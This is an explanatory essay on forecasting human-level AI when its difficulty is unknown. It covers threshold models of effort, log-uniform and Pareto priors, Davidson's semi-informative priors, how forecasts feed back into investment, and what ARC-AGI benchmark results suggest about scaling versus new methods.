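# Forecasting human-level AI and directing research towards it when its difficulty is unknown

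## What it means not to know how hard human-level AI is

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Large technology companies are spending heavily to try to build it, forecasters publish dates for its arrival, and governments and charitable funders plan around those dates. None of them knows how much work it will take, or whether today's methods, which mostly consist of training very large neural networks on text and other data, could produce it on any budget. Anyone who tries to do something for the first time faces this uncertainty to some degree, whether they are building a commercial fusion reactor or proving an old conjecture.

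### A team that has not succeeded

Suppose a team set out ten years ago to build a program that could learn any office job from the instructions a new employee would get. The team has used the same method throughout, on bigger computers every year. Each version does more than the last, but none has reached the goal, and the team's funder wants to know whether to continue.

There are three possible explanations. The method may be sound and need more of the same effort, in which case the funder should probably keep paying. Or the method can't do the job at any price while some other method could, and the money ought to go into looking for the other one. Or the target itself is at fault, because it is impossible or because the team stated it so loosely that nobody could tell when they had hit it. (Does "any office job" include one that consists mostly of calming down angry customers?)

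The funder should expect ten years without success in each of these cases, so they can't use the lack of success to tell the cases apart. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the funder held the views in the middle column before the work began.

| Possibility | Before the work | After ten years without success |
|---|---|---|
| The method succeeds within ten years | 10% | 0% |
| The method succeeds, but needs more effort | 40% | 44% |
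| Only a different method can succeed | 30% | 33% |
| The target is impossible or ill-defined | 20% | 22% |

The middle column shows the funder's prior, the probabilities before taking a piece of evidence into account. The right-hand column shows the posterior, the probabilities afterwards (they add up to 99 because of rounding). The failure rules out an early success and spreads its 10% proportionally across the other possibilities, so their ratio is still 4 to 3 to 2. The chance that the method ever works falls from 50% to 44%, but only because an early success is no longer possible. To tell the remaining explanations apart, the funder needs a different kind of evidence, such as how quickly the results improve as the budget grows.

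Working on a project doesn't necessarily reveal how hard it is. Steve Newman (2025), in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, describes large software projects that he finished by grinding away, without a moment when a confusing problem became clear. He couldn't tell whether he had overcome the difficulty or overlooked it, and sometimes it turned out that he had overlooked it. He wonders whether progress towards AGI will be similar, with no key insight that anyone can find even in hindsight.

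### Difficulty as a threshold of effort

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, written around 2014 by a group that studied how to choose between large problems, gives a simple measure of how hard a problem is. In its model, every problem has a difficulty, D, which is the amount of effort needed to solve it. The problem stays completely unsolved until people have put in that much effort, and then it is solved. For AI, effort means computation, money and researchers' time.

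A graph of success against effort, drawn after human-level AI has been built, stays at zero until effort reaches D and then jumps to one. Nobody knows beforehand where the jump is, so an honest forecast rises gradually. The rise is gradual because the forecaster is uncertain, not because the problem is solved bit by bit.

Suppose the team has put in effort z and has not succeeded. It has learned that D is at least z, and possibly nothing more. The Global Priorities Project states that even this conclusion requires the team to be able to recognise success. If the target is badly defined, the team might have passed D already without anyone being able to show it.

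The three explanations can all be stated in terms of D. If the method is sound but underfunded, D is finite and larger than z. If the method is wrong, D is infinite for that method but finite for some other one, and the total effort required includes finding the other method. If the target is impossible, D is infinite for every method. If the target is ill-defined, D is undefined.

The Global Priorities Project's model covers only targets that can be reached. A reader pointed this out by asking how long one should practise a levitation spell from the Harry Potter books before expecting it to work. The author replied that the model gives the chance of success assuming that success is possible. Someone who thinks it is possible with probability p should multiply the value of the work by p. Another reader described an engineer who gives a 25% chance that a bridge can meet some harsh constraints,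 and who would lower that to below 10% after working for a certain time without finding a design. By Bayes' rule, this makes sense only if the engineer thought that, if a design existed, there was more than a two in three chance of finding it by then. People who have no such expectation about human-level AI can learn much less from its absence.

The threshold is a simplification, as the author acknowledges in the article. Progress also depends on luck and on how well the money is spent. When a reader objected that technical progress is rarely all-or-nothing, the author agreed that the model would not always fit. This is a real limitation for AI, since systems become useful for many things long before they match people at everything. The definition works better for a milestone, which is a stated capability whose arrival can be dated, such as a particular score on a particular test. Human-level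 AI is a milestone if someone defines it precisely enough.

The article calls the difficulty of human-level AI, D, unknown when one doesn't know it even to within a factor of ten. It proposes a rough test, which is that one should not assign more than 30% probability to D lying between X and 10X, for any amount X. Somebody who is 60% sure that human-level AI will cost between one and ten trillion dollars fails this test, and has a much easier planning problem than most. The test does not cover how to turn the wider kind of ignorance into usable probabilities.

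### Why earlier jobs are a poor guide

Most large undertakings are easier to estimate than human-level AI. Giving every child a laptop would be a huge project, but we can estimate its cost because it means repeating a known task many times. The Global Priorities Project puts some intellectual work in the same class. Some pages take longer to proofread than others, but the differences average out over a 100,000-word book, so an editor can quote a price with some confidence.

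A one-off research problem has no history of earlier instances from which to estimate the effort it will take, because people need to solve it only once. The first solution can take enormous effort, but repeating it is trivial. The article's examples include an economical fusion reactor, machine superintelligence, and the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

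Breaking the problem into parts is of limited help in judging its difficulty, because a single part may account for nearly all of it. A team that has solved nine of ten sub-problems may have done most of the work or hardly any of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar observation about AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the researchers checked. They note that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

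Parts of AI research resemble the laptops. A company that has built several data centres can estimate the cost of another. But it can't tell from that estimate whether a model trained there will be able to do everything a person can, and nobody has built such a model before.

### Approaches, scaling and exploration

An approach is a family of methods that people pursue together, such as large neural networks trained on text. Many writers call this a "paradigm". Scaling means putting more computation, data or money into an approach already in use, while exploration means trying to find a different one.

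The boundary between one approach and the next is blurry. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) classes a topic as an evolution of the current paradigm partly based on whether a very large research community is already working on it with frontier-scale models. The paper considers some of these evolutions necessary for human-level AI. One of its examples is test-time scaling, in which a trained model does better by using more computation on each question, without becoming larger. The paper reserves "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely novel architectures or training methods, and regards these as much harder to predict.

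This is a sensible working rule, but it means that an odd idea a few people pursue today becomes an evolution of the current paradigm once thousands of people take it up. Two forecasters could therefore watch the same history and disagree about whether the old approach reached human-level AI or a new one had to replace it. They should agree on what would count as leaving the current approach before they argue about whether it is enough.

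### Whether the target is well defined

AGI has no agreed definition, and the choice of wording can move forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues list several competing definitions and mostly use the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which leaves open how much "most" is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap reflects the time an economy takes to adopt a technology, but the survey also found that different wordings of the same milestone shifted the answers by ten to fifteen years.

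The same looseness lets people announce success. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) says more generally that AGI was once a technical term but its meaning has shifted.

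Some researchers conclude that there's no coherent threshold to forecast, because AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others, and there's no agreed way to combine these into one measure. Sarma and colleagues answer that if AGI means doing all tasks at the level of a human expert, the definition is still coherent, and uneven progress only means that AI hasn't reached that level on every task yet. That seems right, but it doesn't make it easier to tell how far off AGI is, and it's unclear exactly which tasks "virtually any cognitive task" covers.

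Precise milestones avoid much of this. However, forecasting platforms have to write down exactly what would settle a question, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this biases their forecasts toward earlier dates, since the narrower target is usually easier to reach. A precise milestone also has to specify a stage, because a system may exist inside a company well before customers can use it, and customers may use it for years before it measurably affects the economy. A prediction of AGI by 2030 is therefore compatible with a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045.

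*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that broad promises about a distant future keep attracting money because nobody can check them in the present. A technology with a narrow purpose, such as insulin, has a harder time recovering from failure, whereas the backers of a vaguely defined one can change what they promise. The paper's evidence is public statements by people who promote AGI, which helps explain how the promise works but doesn't show that it is false. Even so, the funder in the example risks never seeing a result that counts as failure.

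### The loop between belief, effort and date

A forecaster of human-level AI may influence when it arrives, unlike an astronomer predicting an eclipse. On the threshold definition, the difficulty is fixed, but the date depends on how fast people put in the effort, and they put in more when they think success is near. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a target needs 100 units of effort. It is twenty years away if people supply 5 units a year, but five years away if a hopeful forecast leads them to supply 20. The results of that work then change what people believe about the difficulty, and therefore how much effort they supply next.

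Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity, and their best example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chipmakers came to treat it as a schedule, and their industry association based its planning documents on it. Gordon Moore thought it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every firm knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep to the schedule.

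The loop doesn't always lead to the truth. If the approach is wrong, optimism can bring in money that buys visible improvements, which sustain the optimism while human-level AI comes no nearer. Pessimism can confirm itself too, since a target that nobody funds stays out of reach. Large investments are therefore weaker evidence than they look. Sarma and colleagues cite spending of more than 300 billion dollars a year on AI infrastructure by four large firms, as of 2025, and point out that the firms spending the most often make the boldest forecasts. Their forecasts and budgets support each other, so they aren't independent evidence.

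Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, has changed his beliefs quickly. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he thought in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or a little sooner, and in October he said 2028 or 2029. The magazine attributes part of the change to progress with agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. This is the part of the loop in which results change beliefs. But Hassabis also acknowledged that he had meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously. A public forecast like this is partly a report of what someone believes and partly an attempt to change what other people do, and it's hard for outsiders to tell how much of each it is.

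### The present dispute

The disagreement in 2026 is largely about which of the explanations applies to AI. Sarma and colleagues say that "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting" is whether scaling existing methods will be enough for AGI or whether it will take fundamentally new ones. Those who expect scaling to be enough, with incremental improvements along the way, tend to forecast AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, will run into fundamental limits tend to say the 2050s or later. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Others find it hard to say what is missing. "Current AIs aren't AGI. But I don't know why," Newman wrote in August 2025, around the release of GPT-5. He suggested candidates, including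 memory and the ability to keep learning on the job, but thought all of them were debatable. By September 2026, after several more generations of models, Huang and Brockman were disputing the claim that current AIs aren't AGI.

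## Giving an unknown difficulty a probability

A funder who can't estimate the difficulty of human-level AI to within a factor of ten still has to decide whether to pay for the next round of work. To compare the cost with the possible benefit, they need a probability of success. Forecasters have proposed three ways to estimate it from very little information. Each starts with a prior over the difficulty, D, and removes the possibilities that past failure rules out. They differ mainly in what a funder using them would expect after a long failure.

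### The log-uniform prior

In the Global Priorities Project's article on problems of unknown difficulty, Owen Cotton-Barratt says that very wide uncertainty about difficulty should look like a broad, fairly smooth curve on a logarithmic scale, probably with a single peak. Over any limited range the curve will be nearly flat, so he proposes treating it as flat. This gives a log-uniform prior, in which every order of magnitude within the range has the same probability.

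Let x be the smallest effort at which success is plausible and y the largest. On the logarithmic scale the prior is a box that runs from ln x to ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. The area of the box has to be 1, so its height is 1 divided by its width, ln y − ln x. The chance of success before effort z is the share of the box to the left of z:

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Each doubling of total effort covers the same width of the box, and therefore adds the same chance of success.

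Now suppose the team has spent z and failed. The part of the box to the left of z has gone, and what remains runs from ln z to ln y. Its area must again be 1, so its height rises to 1/(ln y − ln z). One more unit of effort covers a width of about 1/z on the logarithmic scale, so the chance that the next unit succeeds is

1 / (z(ln y − ln z))

The lower bound x no longer appears. It affects how surprising the failure was, but not what to expect from here if the approach can work.

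As an invented example, suppose that scaling is enough to reach human-level AI, that the effort required lies between 1 and 1,000,000 units, and that people have put in 1,000 so far. The prior covered six orders of magnitude, and three are left. The next tenfold increase, to 10,000 units, therefore has a 1/3 chance of succeeding. A doubling covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so the next doubling has a 0.3/3, or 10%, chance. Both figures assume that scaling can succeed with enough effort, so they leave out the chance that it can't.

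These probabilities depend mostly on the upper bound. If it were 100,000 units, the next doubling would have a 15% chance of success and the next tenfold increase 50%. If it were a billion, the chances would be 5% and 17%. Someone with no idea how hard the problem is will struggle to say which bound is right, and the method doesn't help them choose.

Cotton-Barratt doesn't claim that the box is very accurate. In the case he draws, it stays within roughly a factor of two of the smooth curve over the central range. The approximation can't hold everywhere, since a flat line with no ends would have infinite area under it. He calls the models crude in a later overview of the work, and offers them as a starting point for rough estimates.

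The box also fits badly when people know something about the limits of the difficulty. If a project includes a routine component that takes 1,000 units, its total difficulty can't be less than 1,000, and much of the probability may lie just above that. Or there may be a slow but reliable method that takes 100,000 units. Then the difficulty can't be more than 100,000, and there should be a spike of probability there in case nobody finds a quicker one.

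Another problem is that the formula always gives the next unit of effort some chance of success, even when success clearly isn't close. Nobody thinks spending another 100 dollars on fusion today will produce a working reactor today. Cotton-Barratt replies that a funding decision depends on the difference extra money eventually makes, and that the period when success is visibly out of reach affects this much less. This reply seems fair for choosing between causes, but less so for forecasting a date.

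### The Pareto prior

A Pareto prior needs no upper bound on the difficulty. Its single parameter, α, determines how quickly the probability falls as the difficulty increases. If people have put in z units of effort without success, the chance that the problem needs more than c times z is c^(−α), and the chance that they succeed with the next unit is α/z.

With α = 0.15, another invented number, the example gives a 10% chance of success in the next doubling (1 − 2^(−0.15)) and 29% in the next tenfold increase (1 − 10^(−0.15)). These are close to the log-uniform figures of 10% and 33% because both formulas divide a constant by z, and at 1,000 units the constants are almost equal: 0.15 for the Pareto prior and 1/ln(1,000), or 0.145, for the log-uniform one. The two priors differ more at larger amounts. The log-uniform prior makes success certain by 1,000,000 units, while the Pareto prior leaves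 a 35% chance that more will be needed.

The argument for the Pareto prior is that someone with no information about the scale of a problem shouldn't get a different answer by changing the units, such as from dollars to cents. A prior with this property has to follow a power law, and it becomes a Pareto distribution once they take into account the effort already spent. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) proposed it for AI in *Predicting AGI*. They also derived it by assuming that research has a fixed but unknown hazard rate, which is the chance of success per unit of time given no success so far. Each year of failure makes high rates less believable, so the expected rate falls.

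Fallenstein and Mennen wanted to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much progress towards AGI was still needed, rather than when AGI would arrive, according to *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They compared this to predicting when an aircraft starts taxiing to the runway, and called the quantity "time to taxi". An AI-generated abstract of their paper gives a 13% chance of taxiing within 30 years, but such an abstract is a weak source for a number, and it would be a mistake to quote the figure as a 13% chance of AGI.

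A model that always leaves some chance of immediate success is better suited to forecasting when researchers will discover how much work remains than when human-level AI will arrive. Researchers could make that discovery at almost any time, but it's hard to imagine human-level AI appearing tomorrow with no warning. Forecasting the discovery therefore partly answers the complaint about 100 dollars of fusion research.

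Because the distribution is skewed, MIRI recommends putting more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median would suggest. In the example, the median difficulty is now about 100,000 units, a hundred times what people have spent, but there's a 10% chance of success within the next 1,000 units. A funder who planned around the median would neglect that possibility.

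The weak point is α, whose value of 0.15 gives sensible-looking answers because it was chosen to resemble the log-uniform case. With α = 1, the next doubling would have a 50% chance of success and the next tenfold increase 90%. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from a very broad class of solved problems, but his article doesn't attempt this, and he thinks most people would find it easier to judge the width of a box. When a reader asked whether any set of solved problems had followed a Pareto distribution, he replied that he hadn't really been defending the distribution and pointed to Fallenstein and Mennen.

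### Counting failed attempts

A third method tries to use a little of what people know about research in general. Tom Davidson used it in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computation went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036. His definition of AGI is slightly stricter than the usual one, because the system must also cost no more than a person doing the same task.

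He starts with the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each day, or here each year, as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and starts with every value of that chance equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2), as if one had seen one success and one failure before starting to count.

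AGI did not arrive in the 64 years from 1956 to the end of 2020, so the chance of failure in 2021 was 65/66. For 2022 it was 66/67, and so on up to 80/81 for 2036. The chance of failure in all sixteen years is the product of these fractions, which is 65/81 because each denominator cancels with the next numerator. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

Davidson thinks this is much too high. The same rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Past failure is the only reason for doubt under the rule, but people already knew that ambitious research seldom succeeds in its first year. He gives the example of someone who expects a new building to stand for about another month because it has stood for one.

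Davidson's solution is to make four inputs explicit. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, which Laplace's rule sets at one half. The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, and a smaller number makes it fall faster. The start date is when failures begin to count, and the trial definition is what counts as one attempt. He calls the result a semi-informative prior.

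If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there is one virtual success, as in Laplace's rule, the chance of success within the next m trials after n failures is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule has N = 2, which gives 16/81. Davidson's preferred first-trial probability for a year of research is 1/300, which gives 16/379, or 4%. (This is the same as 1 − 363/379, the form that comes from multiplying the yearly chances of failure.)

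The formula also shows how little the 64 years of failure matter. With N = 300 and no failures, the chance of success in sixteen years would be 16/315, or 5%, and the failures reduce it only to 4%. As Davidson points out, anyone who gives a very low probability within this framework must have thought before the research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. They can't justify the low probability by pointing to decades of failed attempts.

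### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The answer depends heavily on the first-trial probability, so the method is only as reliable as the reasons for choosing that probability. Davidson looks at four reference classes, groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested first-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance |
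|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, few of which should succeed in any decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
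| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The best data come from the mathematical conjectures, which Davidson considers least like AGI. The class he considers most relevant leaves out fields that failed, and he tries to correct for this in the conservative estimate. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would presumably give a much lower number. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which implies a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036. He accepts that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

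Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, explains the method in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), which agrees that the choice of reference classes makes a very large difference. The explanation mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is actually the chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have given a 15% chance by 2036.

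The other inputs have less influence when a trial is a year. Halving the number of virtual successes lowers Davidson's 4.2% to 3.6%. Starting the count in 2000, roughly when a very large buyer could first afford computing power comparable to a human brain, raises it to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2% if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as one in the twentieth century. If each year instead counts in proportion to the technological progress made in it, the years before 1956 amount to about 139 modern ones and the probability is 3%.

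### Counting researchers and computation

Years are a poor measure of effort when a field is growing quickly. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation, defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years devoted to AI so far. He sets the first-trial probability so that the answer would be the same as before if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for all American research. He estimates from the growth in published papers that it was actually growing at about 11% a year. This faster growth means more trials each year, which raises the central estimate from 4% to 8%.

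Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 rises to 15% when a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. Computation was becoming cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so he expected a great many trials by 2036. This estimate averages four calculations, including one that uses a log-uniform prior like Cotton-Barratt's. The prior runs from 10^21 operations, enough to run a system the size of a human brain for two weeks, to 10^41, an estimate of all the computation performed by nervous systems during evolution. Davidson assigns a 20% chance to AGI needing more than that and spreads the other 80% evenly, so each order of magnitude gets 4%. This calculation gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if spending grows slowly and 29% if it grows quickly.

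For his overall estimate, he first gives 30% weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that made AGI by 2020 more likely, since AGI didn't arrive by then. This gives his central estimate of 8% by 2036. His low estimate of 1% uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and ignores computation. His high estimate of 18% uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, mostly late start dates and very high spending. He describes both as quite extreme, because the low one combines several cautious assumptions and the high one several bold ones.

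These numbers date from 2021, and their assumptions about spending are out of date. Davidson considered three possible costs for the largest single training run by 2036: 100 million dollars, 1 billion and 100 billion. The largest run he knew of, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about 4.6 million. Sarma and colleagues' 2025 figure of more than 300 billion dollars a year for AI infrastructure isn't the cost of one run, because it covers data centres that train many models and also serve customers. But it is 3,000 times Davidson's low assumption, and firms building on that scale are unlikely to keep their largest run below 100 million dollars until 2036. His central assumption of 1 billion also looks too low, although infrastructure spending isn't enough to establish that.

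If companies bought computation sooner than Davidson expected, some of the trials he placed in the 2030s have already taken place and failed, so a forecaster today can't simply switch to his high-spending estimates. The forecaster would have to count the failures so far and then estimate how many trials are still to come, which also depends on how fast effort grows from here. Using his original spending assumptions, Davidson calculated that his 8% would drop to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI, but neither figure is a current forecast.

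A bigger problem with using these probabilities today is that the person in isolation doesn't know what AI systems can do. Davidson excluded this evidence to get a starting point that people could then adjust, and he acknowledged that some would consider it the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. In 2026, when the head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI say that AGI has arrived, it's at least as plausible that the omission makes the probabilities too low.

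The framework also includes no information about how many parts of the problem remain. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements. When he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same and assumed nothing about which parts were finished, the 4.2% estimate rose to 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with a hundred, because early success became less likely and later success more likely. But the estimate falls sharply if several parts are known to be unsolved. Under Laplace's rule, the 20% chance by 2036 falls to 4% when two independent parts remain and to 0.8% when three do. This assumes the parts are truly independent, so that solving 997 of them quickly would give no evidence about the last three. Such independence seems unlikely for AI.

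### What more failure would mean

In the invented example, all three methods can give the next doubling a 10% chance of success. The table shows the chance each method would give the following doubling if that one and several more failed. The last column applies Davidson's rule by treating each doubling as a trial, with one virtual success and a current chance of 10%.

| Further doublings that have failed | Log-uniform, up to 1,000,000 units | Pareto, α = 0.15 | Davidson's rule |
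|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 13% | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 7% |
| 9 | 100% | 10% | 5% |

Under the log-uniform prior, each failed doubling raises the chance that the next one will succeed, because D must lie below the upper bound and the range left for it keeps shrinking. Under the Pareto prior, the chance stays the same. Under Davidson's rule, it falls, because each failure suggests that doublings are less productive than they seemed.

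The right method depends on whether some level of effort would almost certainly be enough. Davidson recommends a log-uniform prior when there is such a level, because his own framework behaves strangely in that case. Suppose someone is sure that AGI needs at least 10^20 operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. To fit this, his framework has to put more than half of the probability below 10^23. For AI, the computation performed by evolution could serve as the upper limit, but only if repeating that computation would be enough to repeat evolution's results. Without a defensible limit, the rising chances in the log-uniform column are hard to believe, and a funder who relied on them would become more enthusiastic after every failure.

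### Whether the numbers are false precision

Many people will feel that something is wrong when a forecaster admits to knowing almost nothing and then gives a 10% chance. The number mostly reflects a choice of bounds or of reference class, although it looks like a measurement.

The objection is serious because ignorance can be represented in more than one way, and the resulting probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose the funder in the example had treated every unit of effort between 1 and 1,000,000 as equally likely to be the threshold, instead of every order of magnitude. After 1,000 units without success, the chance of success in the next doubling of effort would be about 0.1%. That is a hundred times lower than under the log-uniform prior, although both priors are flat over the same range, one in units of effort and the other in orders of magnitude.

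There's good reason to prefer the log-uniform prior here. Treating every unit alike means being 90% sure that the difficulty lies between 100,000 and 1,000,000 units, simply because most of the units are there. That fails the Global Priorities Project's 30% test. The log-uniform prior over six orders of magnitude gives each of them 17% and passes. But the test only rules out some priors, and doesn't determine whether the upper bound should be a million or a billion. Davidson's work also left him distrustful of priors whose main attraction is simplicity or symmetry.

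Cotton-Barratt's reply to the general worry is that we make decisions anyway, so we already make implicit judgements about the chance of success. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 12,500 units of effort to the funder and the next doubling takes 1,000 (both figures are invented). Funding it makes sense only if the chance of success is at least 8%. A funder who refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to fund the doubling, and so acts as if the chance were either above or below 8%.

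I think this reply counts against the idea that one can avoid probabilities by staying silent. But a funder's decision shows at most whether their probability is above or below 8%, and it may not show even that, since funders also pay for research to gain prestige or because they fear a competitor. And the fact that everyone needs a probability doesn't show that any particular formula gives a good one.

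The formulas can show whether ignorance of the difficulty matters for the decision. With upper bounds between 100,000 and a billion units, the log-uniform prior gives the next doubling a 5% to 15% chance of success. If success were worth 50,000 units, the funder would need only a 2% chance, and should fund the doubling whichever of those bounds is right. If it were worth 12,500 units, they would need an 8% chance, which falls inside the range, so the formula can't settle the decision and they would need evidence about the difficulty itself.

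## Judging whether the target is hard or the approach is wrong

The chances given so far in the invented example hold only if scaling can reach human-level AI with enough effort. The funder doesn't know whether it can, so they also need a probability that it can't, and a way to revise that probability as results come in.

### What failure alone shows

Suppose that before any work began, the funder gave "scaling suffices" and "a different approach is needed" a 50% chance each (again, invented figures). As before, the difficulty is equally likely to lie in any of six orders of magnitude if scaling suffices, and the team has covered three of them without success.

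Twelve equally likely cards can represent the possibilities. Six stand for "a different approach is needed", and each of the other six stands for a different order of magnitude at which scaling might succeed. Each tenfold increase that fails removes one scaling card. After three failures, three of the nine remaining cards are scaling cards, so the chance that scaling suffices has fallen from one half to one third. But the chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds has risen from one in twelve (8.3%) to one in nine (11.1%).

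After the failures, the funder should trust the approach less but expect more from the next step. The chance that the next step succeeds is the chance that scaling suffices, multiplied by the chance of succeeding at this step if it does. The failures cut the first chance from 1/2 to 1/3, but they doubled the second from 1/6 to 1/3 because only three steps remain at which scaling could succeed. The chance that the next step succeeds therefore rose from 1/12 to 1/9.

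A constant hazard rate gives the opposite result. Suppose that, if scaling suffices, every tenfold increase has a 1/6 chance of success however many have failed before it, which is how the Pareto prior behaves. Three failures in a row then have a (5/6)³, or 58%, chance of happening if scaling suffices, and are certain if it doesn't. The chance that scaling suffices falls to 37%, and the chance that the next step succeeds is a sixth of that, or 6.1%. Each failure lowers the funder's confidence in scaling without making the next step more likely to succeed if scaling does suffice.

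| Failed tenfold increases | Scaling suffices (log-uniform) | Next one succeeds (log-uniform) | Scaling suffices (constant hazard) | Next one succeeds (constant hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.3% | 50% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 33% | 11.1% | 37% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 14% | 14.3% | 29% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 4.2% |

Under the log-uniform assumption, the chance of success rises until the range runs out and then drops to zero, so the estimate still depends on a defensible upper limit. Even with such a limit, the next tenfold increase takes another 9,000 units, nine times what the team has used so far, and a slightly higher chance of success doesn't make that a better use of resources.

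### Evidence that separates the two better

Under the log-uniform prior, three failures are certain if a different approach is needed and 50% likely if scaling suffices. They are only twice as likely in the first case, so they are weak evidence that a different approach is needed. The funder should look for observations that are much more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

Suppose the team's scores have also levelled off, with each budget increase bringing less improvement than the last. The funder thinks there was an 80% chance of seeing this if a different approach is needed and a 20% chance if scaling suffices (both figures are invented). The chance that scaling suffices then drops from 33% to 11%, and the chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds drops from 11.1% to 3.7%. If the scores were still climbing steadily, the same assumptions would raise these chances to 67% and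 22%. The shape of the curve can therefore change the estimate more than failure across three tenfold budget increases, if the funder is right about how the curve would behave in each case.

Scores can level off for reasons that have nothing to do with the approach. A failure that persists across models of very different sizes is stronger evidence that the approach is wrong, especially on tasks that people find easy. If a small change of method then removes the failure, the system probably needed that change rather than more of the same. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, a series of puzzle tests, have produced examples of all three.

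### ARC-AGI-1 and the jump of late 2024

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test how well AI handles problems it hasn't seen before. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per task on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded.

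Companies scaled up their language models for years with little effect on their ARC-AGI scores. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The winner of a 2020 competition had already reached about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations.

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. It scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computation. The extra computation roughly halved the failures, but o3 achieved most of its gain over GPT-4o with only six samples. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," Chollet wrote, and he concluded that further progress would depend on new ideas.

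Later results on this test support him. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they ran without test-time reasoning. A change of method therefore fixed most of a failure that had persisted through years of scaling. However, OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training. OpenAI then released a different version of o3, which ARC Prize found scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a successor that uses the same kind of grids but requires longer chains of reasoning.

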